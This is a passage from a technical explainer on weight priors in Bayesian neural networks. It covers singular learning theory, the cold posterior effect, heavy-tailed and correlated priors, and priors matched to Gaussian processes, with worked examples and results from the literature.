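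The network f(x) = a·tanh(bx), again with a target of zero, shows the effect. For small weights, the loss is roughly proportional to a²b² and the Jeffreys density to |a|·|b|³. Hironaka's coordinates now give (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for a and (3 + 1)/2 = 2 for b. λ is the smaller of these values, so λ = 1.

| Loss | Prior density on the square | Probability of a loss below e | Value at e = 10⁻⁶ | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
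| a² + b² | Uniform | πe/4 | 0.0000008 | 1 | 1 |
| a²b² | Uniform | √e · (1 + ½ ln(1/e)) | 0.0079 | ½ | 2 |
| a²b² | Proportional to \|a\|·\|b\|³ | 2e − e² | 0.000002 | 1 | 1 |

Watanabe proved in general that when a model has d weights and contains the true rule, λ is at most d/2 under a positive prior and at least d/2 under the Jeffreys prior. For networks with one hidden layer, the Jeffreys prior gives exactly d/2, so the benefit of redundant weights disappears. In the example with 1,000 hidden neurons and a million examples, the predicted excess loss is 0.051 under the Jeffreys prior and at most 0.00075 under a positive one. Watanabe concludes that the Jeffreys prior is useful for choosing between models but not for generalisation.

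The Jeffreys prior thus cancels the advantage that simple functions get because many weight settings produce them, much as giving all programs equal probability removed the advantage of short ones in Buzaglo and colleagues' illustration.

### Mixture models: empty or merge?

The Jeffreys prior changes the rate of learning. A theorem about mixture models shows that a prior can also determine which part of the solution set the posterior ends up in, even with unlimited data.

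A mixture model describes data that come from several overlapping groups. Component j has a share pⱼ of the data and its own distribution with d parameters, such as a mean and a variance. If the model has more components than there are groups, it can fit perfectly in two ways, both of which give the same predictions. An extra component can be empty, with a share of zero and arbitrary parameters, or it can duplicate a real one, so that the two have the same parameters and split its share.

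The usual prior on the shares is a Dirichlet distribution, with density proportional to the product of the terms pⱼ^(α−1). As a share approaches zero, this density diverges if α < 1 and vanishes if α > 1. Rousseau and Mengersen proved in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models* (2011) that, under fairly general conditions, surplus components empty if α < d/2, and components merge, each keeping a substantial share, if α > d/2.

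The threshold comes from comparing how much prior probability lies near each kind of solution. Suppose the data come from one normal distribution with known variance, and the model has two components whose means are unknown, so d = 1. Fitting n examples well requires an excess loss of at most about 1/n.

1. In the empty solution, a surplus share p changes the predicted density by an amount proportional to p, and the loss by about p². The share must therefore be below about n^(−1/2), which has prior probability proportional to n^(−α/2).
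2. The mean of the remaining component must be within about n^(−1/2) of the truth. This contributes a factor of n^(−1/2), for a total of n^(−(1+α)/2).
3. In the merged solution, the average of the two means, weighted by their shares, must also be within n^(−1/2) of the truth. But moving the two means apart by δ around that average changes the density only by about δ², and the loss by about δ⁴. The gap can therefore be as large as n^(−1/4), and the total is n^(−3/4).

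The learning coefficient is the smaller of the two exponents, (1 + α)/2 and ¾, which are equal when α = d/2 = ½. With α = 0.1, the exponents are 0.55 and 0.75, so the second component empties. With α = 1, they are 1 and 0.75, so the components merge. In general, each surplus component adds α/2 to the exponent if it empties and d/4 if it merges.

The preference grows slowly with n. With 10,000 examples, the factors that depend on n favour the empty solution by only about 6 to 1 for α = 0.1, and the merged solution by 10 to 1 for α = 1. Rousseau and Mengersen's simulations, with 100 to 5,000 observations from a single normal distribution, fit the theory. With one parameter per component and α = 1, both means approached the true value, but the shares stayed unstable even in large samples. With more parameters per component, one component became effectively empty, although results differed between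 repetitions at two parameters and α = 1, which is the case α = d/2 that the theory leaves undecided.

In practice, a surplus component's share may approach zero but still be large enough to make the component look real. *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* (2015) therefore looked for smaller values of α that leave surplus components with no observations. A small α is unnecessary in a Dirichlet process mixture, which has infinitely many components. *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (2026) proves a similar concentration for every value of α. It explains that such a process is the limit of Dirichlet priors with parameter α/M as the number of components M grows. Each component's parameter therefore eventually falls below any threshold.

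The theorem proves that the prior can determine where in the solution set the weights lie, but the possible locations all make identical predictions. Generalisation improves because λ is smaller, which lowers the predicted excess loss from 0.75/n to 0.55/n in the example. Neural networks also have alternative solutions of this kind, since a surplus neuron can have an outgoing weight of zero or copy another neuron. A Gaussian prior is positive and finite at both kinds of solution, so changing its width cannot alter λ, whereas a prior that diverges at zero could.

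### More weights than examples

All these results hold for a fixed network as the number of examples grows without limit. Large networks often have more weights than there are training examples, and Watanabe acknowledges that even a huge dataset is far from infinite for a deep network. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls the theory "inherently asymptotic" and begins to extend it to finite amounts of data.

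The difference matters because the training loss has more solutions than the expected loss. In the three-weight linear model, one example left a plane of solutions, and the prior alone determined how the posterior spread over it. Three linearly independent examples without noise would fix all three weights, and every positive prior would then give the same answer. Singular learning theory describes the second situation, so the finding that smooth priors share the same λ is no reason to think that the prior is unimportant when examples are scarce relative to weights.

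The theory also requires the loss to be analytic and the examples to be independent. The loss of a ReLU network is not analytic in general, although *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023) derives an upper bound on the free energy of these networks that does not grow with surplus layers. If the network cannot represent the true rule and also has redundant weights, the expansion can take a different form.

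Watanabe argues that nobody can have prior knowledge about the value of a single weight, because many weight settings give the same predictions and so a single weight has no fixed meaning. He therefore recommends treating the prior as part of the model and choosing its width or other settings by cross-validation or by the model evidence.

### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

The local learning coefficient applies the same definition to a small region around one solution. The coefficient of the whole model is the smallest local one. Direct volume estimates measure the size of a region at a fixed loss cutoff, while the local coefficient measures how fast the region shrinks as the cutoff falls. Rescaling the weights changes the curvature but not the local coefficient. For example, if the model is f(x) = abx and the solutions are the points where ab = 1, the local coefficient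 is ½ at all of them.

Exact values exist for only a few kinds of network, so researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which applies the method to transformers, gives the formula

estimate = nβ × (average training loss of the samples − training loss at w*),

where w* is the trained solution and the samples come from a density proportional to

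exp( −nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² ).

The number β, usually set to 1/log n, softens the effect of the data, and γ keeps the samples near w*. The formula works because the samples have an average excess loss of λ/(nβ) if the volume of weight space with excess loss below t grows like t^λ.

The second term in the exponent is an isotropic Gaussian prior centred on the trained weights instead of zero, and it can bias the estimate. A direction with curvature h should contribute ½, but contributes only ½ · h/(h + γ/(nβ)). With 50,000 examples and γ = 100, a direction with curvature 0.02 contributes 0.24. The experimenter's choice of γ therefore affects the estimate by changing how flat a direction must be before it is ignored.

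*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) measured the error in networks where the right answer is known. These networks have only two parameters, reuse the same weights in every layer, and apply a power function, such as squaring, between layers. The table gives the results for squaring.

| Layers | Exact coefficient | Sampling estimate | Error |
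|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

Every estimate was too low, but the estimates ranked the networks correctly. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used one fixed set of sampler settings, and better tuning might reduce the errors. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested samplers on much larger networks, with up to about 100 million weights. These networks are linear, so their exact coefficients are known. Samplers that adapt their step size to each weight did best, but they may still be inaccurate on transformers, whose exact coefficients are unknown.

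Even an accurate coefficient would not show that a network generalises. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, note that the theory covers only Bayesian inference, and that the link between the local coefficient and the generalisation of ordinarily trained networks has so far been empirical. They prove two results that begin to explain it. At any local minimum of the expected loss, the number of directions with non-zero curvature is at most 2λ. Near a global minimum, the number of functions that differ by more than a tolerance τ is at most

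(1 + C/(τ − ρ))^(2λ),

for constants C and ρ and any τ above ρ. A small λ therefore means that the region contains few distinguishable functions, however many weights the network has. The bound does not cover tolerances below ρ, and it applies to the neighbourhood of a solution that already generalises as well as possible, so it does not explain how training gets there. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, treats it as an open question whether the learning coefficient predicts which solution gradient descent selects.

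## Do heavy-tailed, sparse or correlated weight priors predict better?

The shape of the prior could matter in practice. Singular learning theory suggests that most smooth priors are interchangeable, but it assumes many more examples than large networks usually have. Researchers can test whether the shape matters by replacing the Gaussian with another prior and comparing predictions on new data. Interest in such comparisons grew after 2020, when an odd result raised doubts about the Gaussian prior.

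### The cold posterior effect

Raising a posterior to a power above one makes it sharper. With a temperature T, the tempered posterior is

p_T(w | data) ∝ [ p(data | w) · p(w) ]^(1/T).

T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and any T below 1 gives a "cold" one. Setting T = 0.1 is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and shrinking the variance of a Gaussian prior to a tenth. As T approaches zero, the posterior concentrates at the MAP solution.

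In the three-weight linear model, cooling to T = 0.01 leaves the posterior centred at (1,1,1) but reduces its standard deviation within the plane from 1 to 0.1. The output for the input (1,2,3) still averages 6, but its standard deviation falls from 1.4 to 0.14. Cooling removes most of the noise that the prior leaves in directions the data don't constrain. Averaging over many draws would also remove this noise in a linear model, but not always in a nonlinear network.

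Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the posteriors of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and of a text network on IMDB film reviews. At temperature T = 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained by SGD. Lowering T well below 1 improved the averaged predictions significantly, which is known as the cold posterior effect.

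T = 1 should be optimal if the prior and the likelihood describe the problem correctly and the sampling is accurate, so the effect implies that at least one of the three is wrong. Wenzel and colleagues suspected the Gaussian prior, partly because the effect grew stronger in larger networks.

### Is the prior to blame?

The sampling was an obvious suspect, since nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly. Wenzel and colleagues used a method that takes noisy gradient steps on small batches of data. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is much slower but more accurate. It treats the weights as the position of a particle:

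1. Give the particle a random velocity.
2. Simulate its motion for a fixed time, using the gradient of the log posterior over the whole training set as the force.
3. Accept the end point with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulation, or else return to the starting point.

On CIFAR-10, each draw took 70,248 gradient calculations over the training set, and the full run took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. At T = 1, the averaged draws reached 89.6% test accuracy, compared with 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 trained networks and 83.4% for a single one. On the film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and the best likelihood of any temperature tested.

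Izmailov and colleagues had also switched off data augmentation, so this doesn't prove that the earlier sampler was at fault. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' own code without augmentation, the effect disappeared there too. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021) adds that Adlam, Snoek and Smith had found the effect in Gaussian-process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula, when the model overestimated the noise in the data. The effect can therefore occur without inaccurate sampling. Inaccurate sampling may still explain the result on film reviews, where Wenzel and colleagues found the effect without augmentation but Izmailov and colleagues, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, did not.

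Data augmentation is enough to produce the cold posterior effect in image networks. According to *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024), Kapoor and colleagues showed in 2022 that the usual way of adding cropped and flipped images undercounts the training data. This makes the likelihood too soft, so the network underfits, and cooling the posterior compensates. But Nabarro and colleagues found in the same year that the effect persists under a more principled treatment of augmentation, so undercounting can't fully explain it.

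Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, proposed another explanation, which is that benchmark datasets contain only images whose labels people agreed on. Suppose three people label an image independently, and each says "cat" with probability 0.8 and "dog" with probability 0.2. All three say "cat" with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and "dog" with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, and the curators discard the image the remaining 48% of the time. If each person gives a label with probability p, the likelihood of that label surviving is proportional to p³ instead of p, which amounts to a temperature of about 1/3 on the likelihood. With S labellers, the best temperature should be roughly 1/S.

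Noci and colleagues tested this by using trained networks as labellers. The cold posterior effect appeared when they curated both the training and test images, but not when they curated only the training images. However, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, showed no effect without data augmentation, which is hard to reconcile with the theory because their training and test images are both curated.

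Evidence that a bad prior contributes to the cold posterior effect comes from small datasets, where it should do the most damage. Noci and colleagues trained on random subsets of SVHN, from 32,768 images down to 4,096, without augmentation. The effect appeared, and it grew as the subsets shrank. Curation would not explain this trend, because taking a random subset doesn't change how many people agreed on each label.

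They saw the same trend in a toy problem with two overlapping clouds of points, where the best possible boundary is a straight line. With 32 training points, the boundary at T = 0.01 looked simpler than the one at T = 1, which suggests that the Gaussian prior gave too much probability to complicated functions. This is good evidence that the Gaussian can cause trouble when data are scarce, but the experiment tried no other prior, so it doesn't show that one would do better.

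In *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Zhang (2024) proved that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the cold posterior effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning it fits the training data less closely than it should. Zhang also showed that a tempered posterior is an ordinary posterior for a different combination of prior and likelihood, so tuning the temperature is an indirect way of choosing another model.

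### What heavier tails change

A heavy-tailed prior gives large weights more probability than a Gaussian does. The table compares some common choices. For priors with finite variance, the last column gives the expected number of weights, out of a million independent draws, that are more than five standard deviations from zero.

| Prior | Density, up to a constant | Weights beyond five standard deviations |
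|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | exp(−w²/2τ²) | 0.6 |
| Logistic | e^(−w/s) / (1 + e^(−w/s))² | 230 |
| Laplace | exp(−\|w\|/b) | 850 |
| Student-t with ν = 3 | (1 + w²/3s²)^(−2) | 3,200 |
| Horseshoe | No simple formula; falls like 1/w² for large w | Infinite variance |

For other values of ν, the Student-t density is proportional to (1 + w²/νs²)^(−(ν+1)/2), and it approaches a Gaussian as ν grows. The horseshoe gives every weight its own Gaussian with a random standard deviation s, whose density is proportional to 1/(1 + s²) for positive s. Many weights end up very close to zero and a few are very large, so statisticians use the horseshoe when they expect most effects to be absent. The horseshoe density goes to infinity as w approaches zero, but it grows only like ln(1/|w|). This is too slow to lower the learning coefficient λ in the one-weight example of the last section, although it raises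 the multiplicity from 1 to 2.

The three-weight model shows how the tails affect the choice between solutions. Both (1,1,1) and (3,0,0) fit the training example.

| Prior on each weight | Preferred point | Ratio of densities |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, τ = 1 | (1,1,1) | 20 |
| Laplace, any width | Neither | 1 |
| Student-t, ν = 3, s = 1 | (1,1,1) | 2.8 |
| Student-t, ν = 3, s = 0.1 | (3,0,0) | 18,000 |

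The Laplace prior gives (3,0,0) and (1,1,1) the same density, because its density depends only on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 3 at both points. A narrow Student-t prior gives one large weight a much higher density than three medium ones, which helps if the true rule is y = 3x₁ and hurts if it is addition. The width of the prior matters as much as its family. Widening the Student-t from s = 0.1 to s = 1 makes (1,1,1) the denser point, whereas a Gaussian gives (1,1,1) the higher density at every width.

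A Laplace prior replaces the L2 penalty with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the MAP solution is often sparse, with some weights exactly zero. A sample from the posterior is not sparse in this sense, because the Laplace distribution gives zero probability to any single value, including zero.

Heavy tails have a theoretical advantage. Suppose most weights should be around 0.01 but a few need to be around 1. A Gaussian with standard deviation 0.01 has a density at 1 that is e^−5000 of its peak. For a Student-t with ν = 3 and s = 0.01, the density at 1 is about one eleven-millionth of the peak, which a modest amount of data can outweigh. Castillo and Egels built on this in a 2024 contraction theorem, a result on how fast a posterior concentrates around the true function as examples accumulate. For ReLU networks with heavy-tailed weights, they proved a nearly optimal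 rate that adapts to the function's smoothness, which the prior doesn't need to specify. Most earlier theorems of this kind needed a prior that also selected the network's size. However, a contraction rate is little guide to which prior predicts best on a given dataset, and the theorem doesn't cover the samplers people use on large networks.

### Priors copied from trained networks

In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) looked for better priors by examining the weights of networks trained by SGD without a prior. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted them reasonably well. This is likely because each neuron responds to a small part of the image, with a few large weights there and many near zero elsewhere. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers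 had heavy tails but the deeper ones were close to Gaussian.

Convolutional networks showed a different pattern. Their basic unit is a filter, a small grid of weights (here 3 × 3) that slides across the image. Weights at neighbouring positions in a filter tended to have similar values. Fortuin and colleagues built this into a correlated Gaussian prior. Weights in different filters are independent, and two weights in the same filter have covariance

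σ² · exp(−distance / ℓ), with σ = ℓ = 1.

The correlation is 0.37 between adjacent positions, 0.24 between diagonal neighbours and 0.06 between opposite corners, so the prior favours smooth filters. For two adjacent weights alone, the prior density is 2.3 times as high at (1,1) as at (1,−1), while an isotropic Gaussian gives both points the same density.

They then compared Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t (ν = 3) priors, as well as correlated priors for convolutional networks. They ran five sampling chains for every combination of prior, network, dataset and temperature, and kept 250 draws from each chain's 2,700 passes through the data. The main experiments took about 10,000 GPU hours.

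| Network and data | Heavy-tailed priors | Correlated prior |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Lower test error at T = 1; cold posterior effect gone or reversed | Not tested |
| Convolutional, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Usually worse than the Gaussian; no cold posterior effect | Slightly better; effect largely unchanged |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Worse than the Gaussian; weaker effect | Better, mainly at low temperatures; stronger effect |

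In fully connected networks, replacing the Gaussian prior improved predictions and removed the benefit of cooling, which supports the view that this prior caused the problem. The results for convolutional networks, however, show that a weaker cold posterior effect is not a reliable sign of a better prior. Heavy tails weakened the effect only because they made predictions worse at low temperatures, and the priors performed similarly at T = 1. The correlated prior strengthened the effect because its advantage was larger at low temperatures.

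The gains did not carry over to regression either. On nine small tabular datasets, the Student-t prior had the lowest median error on four, the Gaussian on three and the Laplace on two. This ranking is doubtful because the separate chains disagreed badly. A standard measure of their agreement, which should be close to 1, ranged from 1.5 to 2.5. Fortuin and colleagues expect no single prior to be best for all tasks and architectures.

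Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to compare priors on the film reviews. They measured 86.6% accuracy with a Gaussian, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with the heavier-tailed logistic. Each figure comes from 80 draws of one chain, so differences this small may be noise. They also found that a wide range of widths for the Gaussian worked well, all of them better than SGD. They concluded that the architecture affects which functions are likely more than the prior on weights does. But the logistic is the mildest of the heavy-tailed priors in the table, and the text network isn't the kind for which Fortuin and colleagues found a benefit.

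### A prior that asks for confidence

If the underlying problem is underfitting, a prior could address it directly by favouring networks that make confident predictions on the training images. Widening the Gaussian doesn't achieve this. Marek and colleagues found that a wider Gaussian made draws from the prior more confident, but the posterior at T = 1 stayed unconfident at every width they tried.

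Their alternative, called DirClip, multiplies a Gaussian prior by a factor for each training image. If the network gives class k the probability p_k, the logarithm of this factor is

(α − 1) · Σ_k max(ln p_k, v).

The factor has no effect when α = 1. When α is below 1, it favours very small probabilities, which usually means that one class gets nearly all the probability. Without the floor v (for example, −10), the factor would grow without limit and the posterior would not be a valid distribution. The factor depends on the training images but not on their labels, so it still counts as a prior. There is one factor per image, so their influence doesn't fade as the dataset grows.

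With ResNet-20 on augmented CIFAR-10 images, lowering α at T = 1 raised training accuracy from 88% to 99% and test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, nearly matching a cold posterior.

When Marek and colleagues started the sampler at random weights with α below 0.8, accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance. The threshold follows from the gradient. Suppose a ten-class network gives almost all the probability to a wrong class. A small gradient step on the class scores raises the right class's score in proportion to α and the wrong class's score in proportion to 8 − 9α. The right class's score rises faster only if α > 8 − 9α, that is, if α > 0.8. Below that value, the prior pushes the network towards more certainty in the wrong class. Accuracy did not collapse when the sampler started from a network that already classified every training image correctly.

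Marek and colleagues also considered a prior with a factor of (largest p_k)^(1/T − 1) for each image. If the right class has the largest probability, p, then multiplying this factor by the ordinary likelihood p gives p^(1/T), which is the cold likelihood. The same correction can therefore go into either the prior or the likelihood, so which one needs correcting is partly a matter of convention. This prior has so many local peaks that samplers get stuck, so cooling remains the practical option.

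### Does the prior matter with faster methods?

Few people have the compute for the sampling behind these results. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) tests whether the prior matters with seven methods that need less. It compares Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy priors (the Cauchy is a Student-t with ν = 1) on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, at temperatures from 1 down to 10^−7, with three runs per setting and no data augmentation. The methods fall into four groups.

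| Methods | How they represent the posterior | Cold posterior effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two mean-field variational methods | A separate Gaussian for each weight | Pronounced |
| Linearised Laplace approximation | One Gaussian around the MAP solution | Mixed |
| Two particle methods on weights | Several networks, pushed apart in weight space | Weak |
| Two particle methods on functions | Several networks, pushed apart in their predictions | Slight |

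The Laplace approximation is unrelated to the Laplace prior. Within each method, the accuracy curves for the different priors largely overlapped. The choice of method mattered much more. Variational methods were the weakest even at their best temperatures, while particle methods often matched or beat SGD. Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the method first, then tune the temperature, and only then work on the prior family.

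This is sound advice for users of these methods, but it doesn't overturn the earlier findings. Cheng and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, for which Fortuin and colleagues had also found little difference between priors at T = 1. They didn't repeat the fully connected experiment, where heavy tails had helped most, or test the correlated prior.

They also fixed the width and other settings of each prior, so that any differences would come from the family. But as the Student-t rows of the three-weight example show, changing the width can reverse what a family favours, so a test at one width per family can miss a benefit that appears at another width.

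Approximate inference methods may also hide the prior's effect. If the data don't constrain a weight, its exact posterior is the prior, including any heavy tails, but a mean-field method replaces this with a Gaussian whatever the prior is. Particle methods use a limited number of networks, mostly near peaks of the posterior, so they may represent the tails poorly. Accurate sampling does represent them and could therefore show differences between priors that these methods miss. Fortuin and colleagues found some evidence of this in their ResNet experiments, where the choice of prior had hardly any effect once they switched to a mean-field method.

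### Pixels that are always black

The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo posterior beat an ensemble on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs but did much worse on corrupted ones, with an average accuracy of 70.9% against the ensemble's 77.0%. In their paper on covariate shift, Izmailov and colleagues traced such failures to weights that the training data do not constrain, such as those on the black corner pixels of MNIST.

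Suppose 100 pixels are black in every training image, so each weight attached to them keeps its Gaussian prior, with standard deviation 0.1. If noise at test time sets all 100 pixels to 1, each hidden neuron's input changes by the sum of 100 random weights, which has standard deviation √100 × 0.1 = 1. The MAP solution adds no extra input because it sets these weights to zero.

Averaging over draws doesn't cancel the disturbance, because ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently. If a neuron's input would be 0 without the random term, its output should be 0. With the random term, the output is positive in half the draws and zero in the rest, averaging 0.40.

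The same thing happens in any direction along which the training inputs never vary. If two pixels are always equal, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, so the difference stays random and adds noise when the two pixels differ in a new image. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST, where the first-layer weights of posterior draws had almost exactly their prior distribution along directions in which the images hardly vary. The MAP solution's weights along those directions were close to zero.

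Heavier tails don't solve this problem, since a weight that the training data don't constrain keeps its prior, whatever shape that prior has. Izmailov and colleagues tried Laplace and Student-t priors, among others, and none closed the gap to the MAP solution on all corruptions. With a Laplace prior, a convolutional network's accuracy fell to chance on brightened and foggy MNIST digits, while an ensemble's stayed above 90%. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.01, which cuts the standard deviation of unconstrained weights by a factor of ten, helped against some kinds of noise but made results on brightened digits worse.

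Their remedy is to make the prior narrow in the directions that the data leave open. The data-covariance prior, which they call EmpCov, gives the first-layer weights a Gaussian distribution with covariance

αΣ + εI,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance s², the weights have prior variance αs² + ε. For an always-black pixel this is just ε. With ε = 0.0001, the disturbance from the 100 pixels has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. In a convolutional network, Σ is the covariance of the small image patches that the filters see. The other layers keep their usual Gaussian prior.

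This prior uses the inputs but not the labels. It improved accuracy on most corruptions for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10, especially against noise, and brought both networks close to the accuracy of ensembles. But on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the average over draws was still less accurate than the MAP solution, and a convolutional network on MNIST needed a further prior on the sum of each filter's weights to improve much.

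Unconstrained directions can also hurt on ordinary test images if there are few examples. Fifty MNIST images span at most 50 of the 784 directions in pixel space, so at least 734 directions leave the first-layer weights free, and new digits will vary along many of them. Izmailov and colleagues compared the MAP solution with the average over posterior draws under a Gaussian prior:

| Training images | MAP solution | Average over posterior draws |
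|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.2% | 90.3% |

This may partly explain why Noci and colleagues found a stronger cold posterior effect on smaller datasets, since cooling moves the posterior towards the MAP solution. It is less clear that the data-covariance prior would help with so little data, because a few images give a poor estimate of which directions really are constant.

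The data-covariance prior can also reduce accuracy when the training inputs vary in a misleading way. Izmailov and colleagues altered the MNIST training images so that ten pixels indicated the class, a signal that was missing from the test images. A fully connected network scored 90.8% with the isotropic Gaussian prior and 87.0% with the data-covariance prior. The ten pixels varied strongly in the training images, so the data-covariance prior allowed large weights on them, and the predictions changed more when the signal was absent.

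## Can a weight prior be derived from functions or learned from other tasks?

Heavy-tailed and correlated priors describe the weights directly, and which of them predicted best varied between networks. Alternatively, people can state what kind of function they expect and work backwards to weights that produce it, or they can learn a prior from networks trained on related tasks.

### Beliefs about functions

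Anyone who wants to predict the carbon dioxide level in the air knows that it rises over the years and follows a yearly cycle. Nobody knows what this implies for the 4,000th weight of a network. A Gaussian process, the limit that very wide random networks approach, can express such beliefs through its kernel, which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. A common kernel is

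α² · exp(−(x − x′)² / ℓ²).

The amplitude α sets the typical size of the function's values, and the lengthscale ℓ sets how quickly they change. With ℓ = 1, values at inputs 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.99, and values at inputs 3 apart are almost independent. With several inputs, each can have its own lengthscale, and a very long one makes the function barely vary with that input. A kernel that gives a correlation of exactly 1 between points a year apart makes every draw repeat yearly.

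A Gaussian prior on weights also implies beliefs about functions, often ones that nobody holds. In *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) sampled the weights of tanh networks with two, four and eight layers from a standard normal prior. The deeper the network, the closer its functions were to horizontal lines. When they sampled weights for the image network LeNet-5, each sample put most of its probability on a single class across the whole MNIST training set.

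### Matching a network to a Gaussian process

Tran and colleagues choose a Gaussian process and adjust the weight prior until the functions that the network computes with weights drawn from that prior resemble draws from the process. They measure the resemblance with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose the network is f(x) = wx, where w has standard deviation σ, and the target functions have standard deviation 2 at x = 1. The Wasserstein distance at that input is 0.80 · |σ − 2|. It falls from 0.80 at σ = 1 to zero at σ = 2, so minimising the distance gives the right prior.

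Real networks have no such formula, so the method estimates the distance by giving each function a score. The distance equals the largest possible gap between the average scores of the two sets of functions, provided that the score never changes faster than the function values do. In the example with σ = 1, the best score is the absolute value of f(1), which averages 1.60 for the target and 0.80 for the network. In general, a second neural network learns the score. For small tabular datasets, Tran and colleagues used these steps:

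1. Pick 100 inputs, 70% of them from the training data and the rest at random.
2. Draw 128 functions from the Gaussian process and 128 from the network, and record their values at those inputs.
3. Train the scoring network for 200 steps to widen the gap between the average scores, with fresh draws at each step.
4. Change the weight prior by one small step that narrows the gap.
5. Repeat until the prior settles.

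The procedure uses the training inputs but not their labels. The target's lengthscale and amplitude vary randomly between draws, so neither has to be set exactly.

In the simplest version, the matched prior is still a zero-mean Gaussian with independent weights, and matching changes only two variances in each layer, one for the weights and one for the biases. A hierarchical version also draws each layer's variance at random, which gives heavier tails. Tran and colleagues compared both with untuned versions and with an ensemble of five trained networks. The table gives percentage test accuracy on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation.

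| Method | LeNet-5 | PreResNet-20 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 71.1 | 87.8 | 82.0 |
| Fixed Gaussian | 74.7 | 85.3 | 81.5 |
| Fixed Gaussian, cold posterior | 74.1 | 87.7 | 82.3 |
| Matched Gaussian | 75.2 | 86.9 | 83.3 |
| Fixed hierarchical | 75.2 | 87.3 | 86.0 |
| Matched hierarchical | 76.5 | 88.2 | 87.0 |

Matching to a Gaussian process improved both the Gaussian and the hierarchical priors on every network, by 0.5 to 1.9 points. But on VGG-16, replacing the fixed Gaussian prior with the fixed hierarchical one gained 4.6 points without any matching. On PreResNet-20, cooling the posterior helped more than matching the Gaussian prior.

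The gains were sometimes larger on tabular data. On a letter-recognition task, accuracy rose from 90.5% with the fixed Gaussian to 96.9% with the matched one, while the ensemble reached 96.5%. On a protein dataset, the matched Gaussian cut the error from 4.38 to 3.66 in a network with two hidden layers, but it was slightly worse than the fixed one in a network with eight.

Much of this benefit may come from having sensible variances, however one finds them. For a network with one hidden layer, Tran and colleagues also tried nine values for each of the four variances, 6,561 combinations in all. Cross-validation found slightly better settings than matching, but it took almost three months of processor time, whereas matching can run on a laptop. Choosing each layer's variances by an approximation to the model evidence did worse than matching when both used the same sampler, possibly because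 the approximation was designed for a different method of inference.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge that there is no theoretical reason to prefer a Gaussian process as the target. It seems an odd choice for photographs, because the kernel above compares images pixel by pixel, and two pictures of cats can differ in almost every pixel. A network whose prior reproduced such a process perfectly would also be unable to learn features, like very wide networks. The matched convolutional networks probably do well partly because they reproduce their target imperfectly.

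### Distances that become infinite

Earlier attempts at matching used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is hard to estimate from samples. In Tran and colleagues' tests, two methods based on it improved the match for a few iterations and then made it worse.

The divergence can also be infinite. If f(x) = wx again, with w drawn from a standard normal distribution, the values at x = 1 and x = 2 are always w and 2w, so every draw lies on one line in the plane of possible value pairs. Suppose the target adds independent noise with standard deviation 0.01 to the function's value at each input. The target then spreads over the whole plane and gives the line zero probability, which makes the divergence infinite. Yet the two sets of functions would look the same on a graph, and the Wasserstein distance between them is at most 0.013.

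Larger networks have the same problem over a continuous range of inputs. *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels* (Alberts and Bilionis, 2026) considers Brownian motion, a Gaussian process whose paths are jagged at every scale. A network with sigmoid activations always computes a smooth function, but Brownian motion produces one with probability zero. The divergence between the two can be finite when they are compared at a limited number of inputs, but it grows without limit as more inputs are added.

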